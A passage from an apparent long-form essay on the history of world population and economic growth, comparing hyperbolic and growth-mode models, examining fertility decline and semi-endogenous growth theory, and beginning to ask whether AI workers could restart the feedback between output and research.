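Roodman models the last twelve thousand years as one process that kept speeding up. Many historians instead describe a few growth modes, long periods with roughly steady growth rates, separated by the arrival of farming and then of industry. On either account, the world economy now grows far faster than it did in antiquity. They disagree mainly about the millennia between the arrival of farming and that of industry, for which the figures are poor.

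### Where the figures come from

Nobody counted the world's people before modern times. Newberry's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) describes three ways to estimate their number. Geneticists can date mutations in living people and infer when populations grew or shrank, but the method isn't yet precise enough to give world totals. Archaeologists can compare how many bones, tools and pots survive from different periods, but some remains decay, and the record is too patchy to cover the whole world over many millennia. So most researchers rely on what Newberry calls educated guesswork. At its best, this means adding up regional estimates by specialists and adjusting them in light of other evidence.

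Many of the guesses come from the same few works. In 1960, Edward Deevey published figures for the time before farming. In 1978, Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published an atlas of world population history that relied heavily on estimates already decades old. They based their figure for the time before 10,000 BCE partly on the population density of present-day gorillas, and joked that on rare occasions they had "pulled figures out of the sky".

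Later authors reused these numbers. Kremer took most of his series from McEvedy and Jones and his oldest figures from Deevey. Maddison used McEvedy and Jones to fill gaps and relied on them for most dates before 1500. The HYDE database, which Dutch researchers built to map past land use, draws on McEvedy and Jones and on Maddison for the years before 1950 (Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues, 2017, *Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene*). The widely used series from Our World in Data (2024) relies on HYDE for the years before 1800.

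Agreement between these series is therefore weak evidence that they are right. De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, compared several and found them close together, except around 5000 BCE, when one was about eight times as high as the others. He warned that this agreement does not show that the estimates are correct. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel traces Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in an older book.

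Some estimates also have a theory of growth built into them. The demographer John Durand gave most of Colin Clark's population figures a D, which meant that Clark had assumed a growth rate instead of using data from the time and place. Jean-Noël Biraben drew a curve through the published figures for each country and extended it into the past. Fitting a growth curve to such numbers may partly recover the curve that the estimator assumed.

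The problem is worse for output. De Long had no income data from before 1820, so he estimated earlier incomes from population growth. Between 1820 and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of yearly population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person, and he assumed that this Malthusian relationship had always held. An error in population therefore affects his output figures twice, through the number of people and through their estimated income. Maddison instead held income at subsistence level before 1500, which also assumes a Malthusian economy. Neither series can serve as an independent test of Kremer's theory, because each assumes part of it.

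Klein Goldewijk and colleagues put the uncertainty in their population figures at 1% for 2000, 10% for 1800, 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 95% for 10,000 BCE. They based these margins partly on the spread of published estimates and partly on their own judgement. They consider the figures acceptable for their purpose because the resulting growth rates seem plausible. That reasoning may be good enough for mapping farmland, but it would be circular in a test of how growth rates changed.

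### How fast did population grow before 1700?

The table gives the average growth rates implied by Kremer's figures, which De Long reprints, and by HYDE.

| Period | Kremer (% a year) | HYDE (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.004 | 0.029 |
| 5000 BCE–1 CE | 0.071 | 0.050 |
| 1–1000 | 0.044 | 0.033 |
| 1000–1700 | 0.119 | 0.087 |
| 1700–1800 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| 1800–1900 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
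| 1900–1950 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

The two series share sources but differ sharply at the start. Kremer's estimate for 5000 BCE is 5 million people, while HYDE's is 19 million. Around that date, the growth rate rises about sixteenfold in Kremer's series, which looks like a jump, but less than doubles in HYDE.

Kremer cited an early acceleration, in which population grew about twice as fast after the year 1 as in the ten thousand years before. That difference comes entirely from the first five thousand of those years, when the population in his data barely grew. From 5000 BCE to the year 1 it grew by 0.071% a year, and from then until 1700 by 0.075%. The corresponding rates in HYDE are 0.050% and 0.055%. Under von Foerster's hyperbola, growth would have been more than four times as fast in the later period as in the earlier one.

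The error margins are too wide for this to be good evidence of steady growth. HYDE puts the population in the year 1 at 232 million, with a range from 58 to 406 million. If we keep the estimates for other dates fixed and use the low figure, growth rises from 0.02% a year in the preceding five thousand years to 0.17% in the following thousand. With the high figure, it falls from 0.06% to slightly below zero.

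### Garfinkel's case for a single transition

Garfinkel tested the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis, his name for the claim that, from the start of farming until the twentieth century, the growth rate tended to rise in proportion to the size of the economy. He fitted the hyperbolic equation to population figures starting in 10,000 BCE, adding one date at a time. His estimate of the exponent B was not significantly above zero until the data reached about 1750. For data ending in 1700, the confidence interval ran from roughly −0.2 to 0.5, which includes 0, the value for exponential growth, but not 1, the value in Kremer's simple model.

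When Garfinkel gave longer periods more weight, the exponent was instead significantly above zero at most dates, but mainly because of the period from 10,000 to 5000 BCE, when people first took up farming. Without that period, the exponent again stayed close to zero until around the Industrial Revolution. When he fitted curves directly to the population figures, an exponential fitted better than a hyperbola with B = 1 between 5000 BCE and the last few centuries before industry.

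He puts little weight on any of these results because he considers many of the data points close to armchair guesses. He concludes that we know very little about growth before the industrial era, and that a one-off transition fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration.

Roodman objected that the essay should have tested whether B is above zero rather than whether it equals 1, because any positive B leads to a blow-up date. Garfinkel accepted the point and said that his essay had mixed the two tests. The distinction matters because Garfinkel's interval includes values such as 0.4, which would mean that the growth rate rose about fourfold between 5000 BCE and 1700 on HYDE's figures and nearly sevenfold on Kremer's. The regression can't distinguish such a rise from no rise.

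Roodman also asked for an explicit statement of what random errors each model allows. Without one, he wrote, he could claim that population follows the profile of the Manhattan skyline and attribute every mismatch to error. Garfinkel conceded that he had never said what would count as support for the hypothesis. He proposed that, with accurate data from 5000 BCE to 1700 and realistic random shocks, the estimated exponent should not be significantly below 0.5, but nobody has data good enough to apply this rule.

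### Evidence from radiocarbon dates

Archaeologists can also estimate past populations from radiocarbon dates, which don't depend on McEvedy and Jones. Radiocarbon dating shows roughly when a plant or animal died. If a region has many dated bones and pieces of charcoal from one century and few from another, more people probably lived there in the first. Researchers add up the dates to get a population curve, then correct it because older remains are more likely to have disappeared.

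Garfinkel looked at published curves of this kind for several regions, including China. Most show a large, concentrated burst of growth, which the researchers often attribute to the start of intensive farming. In many, the population then levels off or declines. Average growth over the few thousand years containing the burst was often about as fast as in standard estimates for the years 1 to 1500. This is some evidence against a steady acceleration, since these regions had matched the later pace thousands of years earlier.

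Garfinkel judged the curves by eye, without doing any statistical analysis of his own, and expected a more rigorous study by Alex Lintz to supersede his. Lintz's master's thesis gave similar results. Lintz found a few jumps and long periods of stagnation, including thousands of years in China after farming began, but no clear link between larger populations and faster growth. The thesis adds only modest support because Lintz attached many caveats and described much of the work as rushed.

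Some researchers also doubt the method itself. Contreras and Meadows (2014) say it is popular partly because large numbers of published dates are easy to collect. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who replied to Garfinkel at length, distrusts the curves most where people were changing how they lived and what objects they made. A settled village may leave far more behind than a hunting band of the same size, so the start of farming could produce a sudden rise in remains without an equal rise in population. Garfinkel himself thought there was about a one in three chance that the data are useless for choosing between the two accounts.

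Christiano also pointed out that the bursts come at different times in different places, often where people were already farming. He had simulated random growth with no built-in breaks, and the results looked much like the radiocarbon curves. An analyst who can pick the breakpoint after seeing the data can nearly always get a good fit by joining two curves. Even if the bursts were real, regional jumps spread over several thousand years could add up to a fairly smooth global rise.

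### Why a phase change is plausible

Garfinkel bases his preference for a transition less on population figures than on the work of economic historians. Most of the prominent ones he has read describe the Industrial Revolution as a change in how growth works. In Robert Allen's account, expanding trade raised wages in England, where coal was also unusually cheap. This made it profitable to invent machines there that saved labour by burning fuel, though the same machines might not have been profitable elsewhere. High employment in trade and manufacturing also encouraged people to learn to read and calculate. Invention eventually became self-sustaining, and other countries copied it.

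The source of energy changed too. Before fossil fuels, nearly all useful energy came from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned. A waterwheel could drive a mill beside the river but could not power anything in the next valley. Garfinkel thinks these energy constraints put a soft limit on growth, and that coal and later electricity removed that limit.

Modern countries show that such barriers can matter more than population. South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of their history, and differences in their institutions explain far more of that gap than differences in their number of inventors. If institutions can hold back a country today, similar barriers could have held back every country before 1700. Economists have also built models in which growth changes pace once technology reaches a certain level, for example when industry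 becomes productive enough to overtake farming.

Christiano replied that a long list of differences between farming and industrial economies doesn't explain a sudden change. If seven independent things each affect growth, they would probably improve at different times, and growth would speed up gradually. Garfinkel answered that they weren't independent, since historians describe one change as setting off another. He added that we can observe things changing together without knowing why. Both replies are fair, but these changes were spread over several centuries, which leaves room for a good deal of gradual acceleration.

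They disagreed about China for similar reasons. Christiano suspected that China would have industrialised within a few centuries of Europe, and noted that its population more than doubled between 1700 and 1800. Garfinkel attributed much of that surge to crops newly introduced from the Americas. He cited estimates that China's industrial sector shrank by half between 1600 and 1840, while income per person fell by about a quarter. McEvedy and Jones estimate that China's population had also doubled between 1000 and 1200, but that growth did not last.

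Garfinkel has the better evidence on this point, but it doesn't refute the hyperbolic model. Christiano guessed that Roodman's equation would have left someone in the year 1000 uncertain by 500 to 1,000 years about the date of an industrial revolution. A Chinese decline lasting two or three centuries is well within that margin. Such a wide margin also makes the model very hard to test against the history of any one region.

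### Acceleration after 1500

Christiano's main argument for a continuous acceleration is that it is simpler. A model with three exponentials needs three growth rates and two transition dates. A hyperbola needs fewer numbers, so it is less able to fit chance variation in the data. If both fit the data equally well, the hyperbola would be more credible.

He also argued that three exponentials fit very badly after 1500, the only period with reasonably good data. The growth rate kept rising rather than moving from one steady level to another. In HYDE, it was 0.09% a year between 1000 and 1700, then 0.47%, 0.56% and 0.86% in the following periods, and it reached 1.8% in the second half of the twentieth century.

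For the earlier period, Christiano preferred to compare growth over very long intervals instead of running a regression. If population grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700, and had grown at the same pace since 10,000 BCE, it would have grown 13,000-fold before the year 1. No one believes it grew that much, so growth must have sped up. But he granted that the argument depends on the population estimate for the year 1. If population only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives about 100-fold growth over the previous ten thousand years. Kremer's and HYDE's figures imply about 40-fold and 50-fold growth, close enough that measurement error could explain the gap.

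Garfinkel gave three reasons not to draw strong conclusions from the data after 1500. A transition that spreads from country to country would not look like two neat exponentials in world totals. Population figures for most of the world are guesses until 1800 or later. And the arrival of American crops in Europe and Asia raised growth at the start of the period for a reason that may never recur.

The first of these seems strongest. Suppose each country jumps from slow to fast growth within a few decades, but Britain does so around 1800, Japan around 1900 and South Korea in the 1960s. World growth would then climb for two centuries even though no single country accelerated for long. The modern record therefore rules out a sudden worldwide jump, but not a transition that spread slowly between countries.

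Christiano was more willing to accept a break at the start of farming. If people both forage and farm, and only the farmed part of their food supply is increasing, growth in total food will speed up quickly once farming supplies a large share. Roodman also found it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes. He objected that although the feedback between people and ideas produces a hyperbola, he knew of no simple equation that produces such episodes from the state of the economy.

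### Hanson's sequence of growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) models economic history as a series of separate growth modes. In the simplest version of the model, world output is a sum of exponentials, one for each mode. Every mode exists from early on and grows at its own constant rate, but a fast-growing mode has no visible effect on total output until it is large enough.

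Total growth can accelerate even when each sector grows at a constant rate. Suppose the old economy doubles every 900 years and a new sector doubles every 15. When the new sector is 1% of output, total growth is 0.12% a year. About a century later, the new sector is half of output and total growth is 2.3% a year. Hanson's historical example is the number of scientific journals, which has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double.

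A plain sum makes every transition fairly sharp, so Hanson also tried a more flexible formula:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old mode, y is the new one, and a sets how abruptly the new mode replaces the old. With a = 1 this is an ordinary sum. A higher value makes the change sharper, and a value near zero makes it very gradual. The table shows his preferred version, fitted to De Long's output series with different figures for the time before 10,000 BCE.

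| Mode | Doubling time | Begins to dominate | Speed compared with previous mode | Value of a at the transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | – | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 246 times | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | 144 times | 0.094 |

This model's average error is 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. But Hanson's formula has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has at most three, so some of the advantage comes from flexibility, as Christiano's argument would suggest. The hunting mode is also less secure than it looks, because its growth rate depends on only three population estimates, for about 2 million, 750,000 and 10,000 BCE.

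The value of 0.094 makes the industrial transition extremely slow. In this formula, total growth is an average of the two modes' growth rates, weighted by x^a and y^a. With Hanson's figures, total growth rises from about 0.5% a year in 1700 to 1.1% in 1800, 2.5% in 1900 and 5% in 2000. His model has a real jump at the start of farming, followed much later by three centuries of continuous acceleration. For the period with the best data, it describes much the same history as the model of one long acceleration.

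It also predicted that the two modes would be equal in 2020, which implies growth of about 5.5% a year. In Roodman's data, world output grew by 3.6% a year between 2010 and 2019. Part of the gap may come from De Long's series, which multiplies growth since 1800 by about four to allow for the value of new kinds of goods. In the late 1990s that allowance added about 0.7 percentage points a year, too little to close the gap. The economy has not been moving towards a doubling time of 6.3 years.

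Hanson's other version, a plain sum of four exponentials, has nearly the same average error. Its doubling times are 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. He finds the 58-year mode hard to interpret and suspects that it serves only to slow the transition to industry. When he fitted each version only to data up to 1900, the four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and his preferred version predicted 22-fold. In De Long's series, output grew 37-fold.

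### A next mode

Hanson then estimated how fast the world economy would grow after another transition like the earlier ones. Growth was 246 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and 144 times as fast under industry as under farming. He also counted the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode, with a doubling time of 34 million years, and growth under hunting was about 150 times as fast as that. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these ratios gives a world economy that would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

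The narrow range is misleading. The four-exponential version fits the past about as well, and it gives possible doubling times from less than three weeks to four years. The preferred version also starts from a 6.3-year doubling time that no one has observed. If we instead use the 19 years that world output took to double after 2000, growth under industry is only 48 times as fast as under farming, and another jump of that size would give a doubling time of about five months.

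Hanson's dates for the next transition are even less certain than his growth rates, as he acknowledged. If each mode ends after output has doubled about as many times as it did in an earlier mode, his preferred version puts the next transition in 1976 or 1996, or in 2072 if he uses the growth of brains as the guide. Counting only the doublings of the new mode gives 2067, 2075 or 2120.

A transition of this kind would give little warning. In Hanson's illustration, the new mode first has a noticeable effect in 2041, when it raises that year's growth rate by about 6%, for example from 4% to 4.2%. Within six years, the economy grows by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. Hanson suggests that a faster mode might exist but not have appeared yet, because some kinds of growth may need an economy above a certain size, density or level of technology. This is a reasonable explanation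 for industry, but it doesn't establish whether another threshold exists.

### A hyperbola that starts around 1700

The physicist Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, combines the two accounts. He fitted the Our World in Data population series from 10,000 BCE to 2023 with the equation

dN/dt = (N/T)·(1 + N/N_B)

where N is population. While N is far below the constant N_B, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is exponential, with population multiplying by 2.7 every T years. Once N is far above N_B, the second term dominates and growth becomes hyperbolic with B = 1. The equation looks like the one for an S-curve with a plus sign in place of the minus.

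For the years before 1700, N_B is 390 million people and T is 2,800 years. (The abstract gives T as 2,080 years, but only 2,800 agrees with the other constants in the paper.) Population therefore grew by about 0.036% a year at first, doubling roughly every 1,900 years. Yakovenko finds that growth stayed close to exponential until about 3000 BCE and then sped up slightly. By 1191, when population reached N_B, the growth rate had only doubled. If this curve had continued, there would be about 0.8 billion people today, and the blow-up date would be 3130.

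After 1700 the data no longer fit that curve, so Yakovenko fits the same equation with new constants. The two curves cross in 1693, where the growth rate rises from about 0.09% to 0.39% a year. The new curve soon becomes almost a pure hyperbola, with a blow-up date of 2030, close to von Foerster's. On this reading, von Foerster was right about the shape of growth in the industrial era but wrong to extend it to all of history.

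Of the descriptions considered here, this one fits the HYDE figures best, but their errors carry over to it. Growth in the eighteenth century was about twice as fast as in the previous seven centuries if we use HYDE's high estimate for 1700, and about sixteen times as fast if we use the low one. A break of some size probably occurred, but the data can't show that growth changed abruptly in the 1690s.

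Yakovenko attributes the break to fossil fuels because carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rose in step with population from 1700 to 2000. But Garfinkel notes that coal mattered little to the economy until the nineteenth century, so it can't easily explain faster world growth in the eighteenth. New crops and wider trade are more likely to have started the change. Carbon dioxide would also have risen in step with population if more people simply burned more fuel.

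Yakovenko extends the curve into the future by replacing its infinity with a smooth peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. The usual estimate for November 2026 is already about 8.3 billion. He used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than the United Nations', but his forecast still leaves almost no room for the growth that would normally come before a peak.

### What each reading implies for the future

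If growth has accelerated continuously, further acceleration would be normal, and the slowdown since the 1960s needs explaining. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) reports that the Industrial Revolution falls almost exactly on trend in a plot of doubling time against world output. AI Impacts calls this analysis very crude and takes no considered view. The plot also depends on the ancient figures whose reliability is in question.

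If history consists of separate growth modes, the recent slowdown is less surprising, because growth within a mode should be roughly steady. The present mode could then last longer than a hyperbola would allow and end in a larger jump. Garfinkel suggests asking how likely at least one more jump is, given that growth has jumped twice. He thinks the probability should be above 50%, though lower than a hyperbolic trend would suggest. With only two cases, the estimate depends heavily on one's starting assumptions, and it doesn't indicate whether the jump would come in this century or in a thousand years.

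A third possibility is closer to the S-curve argument. One commenter on Garfinkel's essay suggested that the number of transformative inventions may be limited, and that people made most of them in the last two hundred years. Growth would then fall back towards zero as the remaining ones ran out. The historical record can't exclude this, because a single transition would look the same up to now whether steady growth, another jump or a long decline came next.

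In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky says he thinks his case for explosive growth would be somewhat weaker, but would survive, if the long acceleration turned out to be an illusion. Whatever happened in antiquity, standard growth models still imply an explosion if machines can do all the work of research and production. And people who dismiss such a change because growth has always been steady would still be wrong, since growth has risen enormously at least once. Christiano thinks the record supports only "maybe, maybe not" on whether growth will soon take off, but that this is still a large change from assuming that the future will resemble the last few decades.

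## Why did the acceleration stop in the twentieth century?

World population growth stopped accelerating because parents chose to have fewer children just as they became able to support more. Growth peaked at about 2.3% a year in 1963 and has since fallen to 0.9%, according to Our World in Data's *Two centuries of rapid global population growth will come to an end* (2023).

Women had 5 children on average in 1950, according to the IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025). The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the average at 3.31 in 1990 and 2.25 in 2024. Without migration, a population needs about 2.1 births per woman to stay the same size in the long run, and more than half of all countries are now below that. World population is still rising mainly because past growth left an unusually large number of young adults. The latest UN projection shows it peaking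 at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The UN gives an 80% chance that the peak will come this century, up from about 30% a decade earlier.

The peak may come sooner. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports on a paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who expect population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056. They put the global replacement rate nearer 2.2, because more children die young in poor countries, and think fertility has probably already fallen below it. According to an American Enterprise Institute summary of Fernández-Villaverde's work, the UN assumes that births will rebound in countries whose populations have already peaked. Recent data favor the lower forecast, since births in 37 countries fell 9.3% short of the UN's projections.

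Income per person, by contrast, has grown by about 1.7% a year in the United States since 1820. That made the average American nearly 30 times as rich by 2019, but the growth rate has hardly risen. An explanation therefore has to cover both why births fell and why incomes in the leading economies then grew steadily instead of speeding up or stalling.

### How the feedback broke

The demographic transition is the change from high death and birth rates to low ones. Death rates fall first, especially among children, while parents go on having large families, so population grows faster than before. Birth rates fall later, and growth slows until births and deaths roughly balance again. The United Nations considers this transition a universal feature of modern development, with countries at different stages.

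The early part of the demographic transition strengthened the feedback between people and ideas, because more children survived to become workers and inventors. The later part broke it, because extra output made people richer but no longer added people who might have ideas. World output in 2019 was about $74 trillion in 1990 dollars. At the subsistence level of $400 a year, that would support 185 billion people, but the actual population was 7.7 billion, with an average of about $9,600 each.

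Biology would soon have stopped population growth from accelerating anyway. Von Foerster's formula required population to grow by 4% a year by 2002. That is about as fast as the Hutterites, a North American religious community with some of the highest birth rates ever recorded, grew at their fastest. The whole world could hardly have matched that rate, let alone exceeded it. Growth instead peaked in 1963, about four decades before the formula would have reached this limit, because parents chose smaller families.

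### Why richer parents had fewer children

Malthus expected people to respond to higher incomes by having more children. A theory of the whole historical record has to explain why they did so for thousands of years and then stopped. Oded Galor and David Weil proposed an answer in *Population, Technology, and Growth* (2000), the founding paper of unified growth theory. Economists working on this theory try to derive the Malthusian economy, the Industrial Revolution and the demographic transition from a single set of assumptions.

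In their model, parents care about both how many children they have and how much those children will be able to earn. Raising a child takes time, and educating the child takes more. Schooling is worth more when technology is changing fast, because educated people cope better with unfamiliar methods. Technology in turn improves faster when the population is larger and better educated.

While the population is small, technology changes too slowly to make schooling worthwhile. Poor parents spend most of their time earning enough to survive, and any gain in income lets them raise more children. The growing population gradually speeds up technological progress until schooling becomes worthwhile. Parents then have fewer children and educate them more, which speeds up progress further and makes schooling even more valuable.

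Suppose parents who are safely above subsistence devote 20% of their time to children. If each child takes 4% without schooling, they can raise five. If schooling adds 4% per child, they can raise two and a half, and if it adds 6% instead, only two. Output still feeds back into ideas, but through more education rather than a larger population. This feedback is more limited because a population can double many times and years of schooling can't.

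In *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (2001), Charles Jones gave a different reason for smaller families. In his model, higher wages let parents afford more children, but they also increase the earnings parents lose by spending time on each child. Near subsistence, the first effect is stronger, because a small raise greatly increases what is left after buying food. Once people are well off, the second effect is stronger, so they have fewer children as wages rise.

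A simplified version with invented numbers shows the resulting rise and fall. Let w be the wage for working full time, with subsistence equal to 1, and let each child take 4% of a parent's time. A parent with b children can then consume c = w·(1 − 0.04b). Suppose parents choose b to make

2·√(c − 1) + 0.5·ln b

as large as possible. The first term is the value they place on consumption above subsistence, and the second is the value they place on children.

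| Wage (subsistence = 1) | Children chosen |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 1.5 | 4.2 |
| 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 2.6 |
| 40 | 1.9 |

These parents have the same tastes at every wage, so a feedback that runs for thousands of years can end simply because people become rich enough.

Jones fitted his full model to estimates of population and income since 25,000 BCE, and Roodman considers it the most thorough calibration of its kind. The model includes Kremer's loop between people and ideas, but Jones found that this loop alone did not explain the timing of the move to modern growth. In his simulation, the most important factor in that move was a rise in the share of output that went to inventors, through property rights and similar institutions. Nobody has measured that share for most of history, so this finding depends on the model being right.

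Neither theory explains recent births very well. According to Aris, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find the steepest declines in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women, and conclude that no standard explanation, including income, women's education, housing costs and urbanisation, accounts for the pattern. Theories of how the transition began may still be right about nineteenth-century Europe. Whatever the cause, extra output has stopped producing extra people nearly everywhere, and the feedback depended on those extra people.

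### Why growth became nearly exponential

Jones's theory of semi-endogenous growth, which he set out in 1995, explains why growth in income might become steady after the link from output to people breaks. Growth comes from research within the economy, but its long-run rate depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, which the theory takes as given. It uses the same equation for ideas as Kremer's general model:

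growth rate of A = c·L^λ/A^β

Here A is technology, L the number of researchers, λ the effect of research effort and β how fast ideas get harder to find. The growth rate stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. If researchers increase by n a year and technology by g, this requires λ·n = β·g, or

g = (λ/β)·n = r·n

where r is the returns to research. In a Malthusian economy, better technology fed more people, so n rose along with A and growth accelerated. Once n no longer depends on A, the same equation gives exponential growth.

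Bloom and colleagues found that research effort in the United States had risen about 23-fold since the 1930s, or a little over 4% a year. With their β of 3.1 and λ equal to 1, that rate sustains technology growth of about 1.4% a year. If the number of researchers grew by only 1% a year, technology would eventually grow by about 0.3% a year.

Research effort grew much faster than population because a rising share of workers went into research. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2022), Jones broke down the 2% yearly growth in US income per person since the 1950s by source. Rising education contributed about 0.5 percentage points and the growing share of people in research about 0.7. Better use of talent and other resources added 0.3, and a larger share of people in work added 0.2. Population growth, the only source that could continue indefinitely, contributed 0.3.

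The other sources of growth must run out. If 1% of workers do research and that share rises by 3% a year, everyone will be a researcher in about 150 years. On this account, the last two centuries look more like a long transition than a permanent state. Rising education and research also offset the fall in US population growth that Roodman pointed out. But the theory doesn't explain why they offset it so exactly for so long, so the steadiness remains partly a coincidence.

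### What if the population shrinks?

If the number of researchers stops growing but doesn't fall, technology keeps improving without limit, though at a slower and slower percentage rate. If the number shrinks at a constant rate, technology approaches a ceiling. Jones reached this result in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), where living standards stagnate while the population gradually disappears.

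The ceiling exists because the total amount of research still to come is finite. If the number of researchers falls by 1% a year, all their future work adds up to only 100 years of work at today's numbers. When λ = 1, technology can still rise by a factor of

(1 + β·g/η)^(1/β)

where g is its present growth rate and η is the yearly rate of population decline. With β = 0 the factor is e^(g/η). The table assumes that technology is now growing by 1% a year and that the share of people in research stays the same.

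| Yearly population decline | Research still to come (years at today's numbers) | Final technology if β = 0 | If β = 1 | If β = 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 22,000 times today's | 11 times | 3.1 times |
| 0.5% | 200 | 7.4 times | 3 times | 1.9 times |
| 1% | 100 | 2.7 times | 2 times | 1.6 times |

If women have 1.8 children on average and a generation lasts 30 years, the population eventually shrinks by about 0.5% a year. At 1.55 children, it shrinks by about 1% a year. The S-curve argument would then be correct about the whole economy, but because the population is shrinking, not because individual technologies level off.

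Jones also considered a government that valued the ideas future people would produce. It would often choose a growing population. But if it waited too long to encourage births, even the best policy might no longer prevent the decline.

One reply is that incomes are already rising in some countries with shrinking populations. *Which Economies Grow with Shrinking Populations?* notes that Japan's population has been shrinking for 15 years and China's for four, and that total output can still rise if productivity grows faster than employment falls. This doesn't contradict Jones, because ideas are nonrival and Japan can use inventions from anywhere. His result concerns the number of researchers worldwide, which has not yet begun to shrink.

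*From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* offers a more theoretical reply, a model in which technological progress can compensate for a declining population. But population growth is also a fundamental driver of long-run growth in this model, so the paper supports Jones's basic premise.

Societies could also draw more researchers from the same population. Jones points out that many talented people, especially women and people in poor countries, have never had the chance to do research. Using their talent could delay stagnation considerably, but it would not remove the ceiling. With β = 3.1 and a population shrinking by 1% a year, ten times as much research from now on would raise the final level of technology from 1.6 times today's level to 3.1 times.

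Births could also recover. Our World in Data reports that fertility tends to fall and then rise again as countries develop, though it isn't clear whether it will rise above two children per woman. The United Nations gives a 0.1% probability that fertility will return to 2.1 children per woman within 30 years in 24 countries where the population has peaked and women have fewer than 1.4 children on average. Money has not helped much in Singapore, where fertility fell to a record low of 0.87 in 2025. The government has committed nearly S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood in its 2026 budget. Over several centuries, communities that keep having large families could come to make up most of the population, which would reverse the decline if their children kept the same habits.

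All these calculations also assume that only people can do research. If AI systems could do it too, the number of researchers would no longer depend on births.

### A ceiling or a broken link?

The end of the acceleration fits two very different accounts. In the first, people, technology and output form a single system that is now approaching its ceiling, so the long acceleration was the early part of a large S-curve. In the second, the system could have kept accelerating, but rising output stopped leading to population growth, and something else might replace that link.

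Yakovenko points out that an ordinary S-curve can't describe the whole record because its percentage growth rate never rises. But a hyperbola with a ceiling can follow both the acceleration and the slowdown. If B is 0.56, as in Roodman's fit to population, and the ceiling is 10 billion, percentage growth is fastest at 3.6 billion people. The world reached that number around 1969, a few years after the actual growth rate peaked. If the peak rate was 2.2% a year, the curve gives about 1% at today's population, close to the actual 0.9%.

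The close match shows that population is following an S-curve, as Thorstad argues, but it doesn't show what created the ceiling. Fruit flies in a bottle stop multiplying when food and space run short, whereas human population growth slowed while people were getting richer and living longer. World life expectancy rose by 8.4 years between 1995 and 2024, according to the United Nations. A shortage of resources would be expected to make people poorer and shorten their lives. The slowdown in population growth is therefore poor evidence that output or technology was near a limit.

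In 2019, drawing on conversations with Paul Christiano, Scott Alexander argued that growth stopped accelerating around 1960 because rich societies, though they could send more people to college, no longer had a dependable way to turn wealth into more researchers. In his account, machines took over much of the work in the industrial era, so output could grow faster than the number of workers. But a tractor could do farmhands' work and still not invent anything. Alexander concluded that AI could make it possible again to turn wealth into research.

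His explanation is plausible, but the date doesn't fit. The worldwide fall in births after 1963 can't have caused a shortage of researchers in the 1970s, when growth in world output slowed, because a child born in 1963 was only 17 in 1980. The earlier fall in births in rich countries is a better candidate, since most research took place there. The end of rapid recovery and catch-up after the Second World War probably also contributed.

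In the graph behind the date, Alexander plotted the economy's doubling time against the number of years before 2020. Counting back from 2020 stretches out the most recent decades and makes their departure from the trend look larger. When a reader counted back from 2050 or 2100 instead, a straight line also passed close to the recent points.

Alexander also suggests that England escaped the Malthusian economy around 1650 because technology began to improve faster than population could grow. But England's population barely grew in the late seventeenth century, and it grew by more than 1% a year in the early nineteenth. It could therefore have grown much faster in the seventeenth century than it did, and late marriage and disease better explain why it didn't.

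Roodman leaves open whether steady growth since the nineteenth century is a temporary departure from acceleration or a stage on the way to slower growth. Three kinds of evidence could help decide between these accounts.

If land and other natural resources were limiting growth because they were scarce and hard to replace, their owners should receive a growing share of income. Farmland alone may once have earned up to a third of output, but all of farming now produces only about 4% of world output. This suggests that a shortage of farmland did not stop the acceleration, though energy or some other resource could still become scarce.

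Research productivity would indicate whether useful ideas are running out. If technology has a ceiling, β should rise as technology approaches it, because each further improvement would take disproportionately more effort. If the only change is that better technology no longer leads to more people, β could stay the same. Bloom and colleagues' estimate of 3.1 is a single average for the period since 1930, so it can't show whether β has risen. Comparable estimates for successive periods would be more useful, if they counted informal invention as well as paid research.

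The most direct test would be to see whether growth speeds up when the number of researchers again rises with output instead of being limited by births. If it did not, that would be strong evidence for a ceiling. The 23-fold increase in US research effort produced no acceleration, as one would expect near a ceiling, but semi-endogenous theory predicts the same result, because steady growth in effort supports only steady growth in technology.

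## Could AI workers restart the feedback in the whole economy?

AI workers could restart the feedback if a richer economy could build more of them, and if they could do the work that now requires people, including research. The economy would then use extra output to build more AI workers, which would produce more output and ideas, as extra people once did in a Malthusian economy.

Davidson calls an input accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Buildings and machines have always been accumulable, because people can invest part of what they produce in making more of them. Labour was accumulable until births fell, and AI systems and robots could make it accumulable again.

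### What changes when output can buy workers

A standard production function for a modern economy is

Y = A·K^0.3·L^0.7

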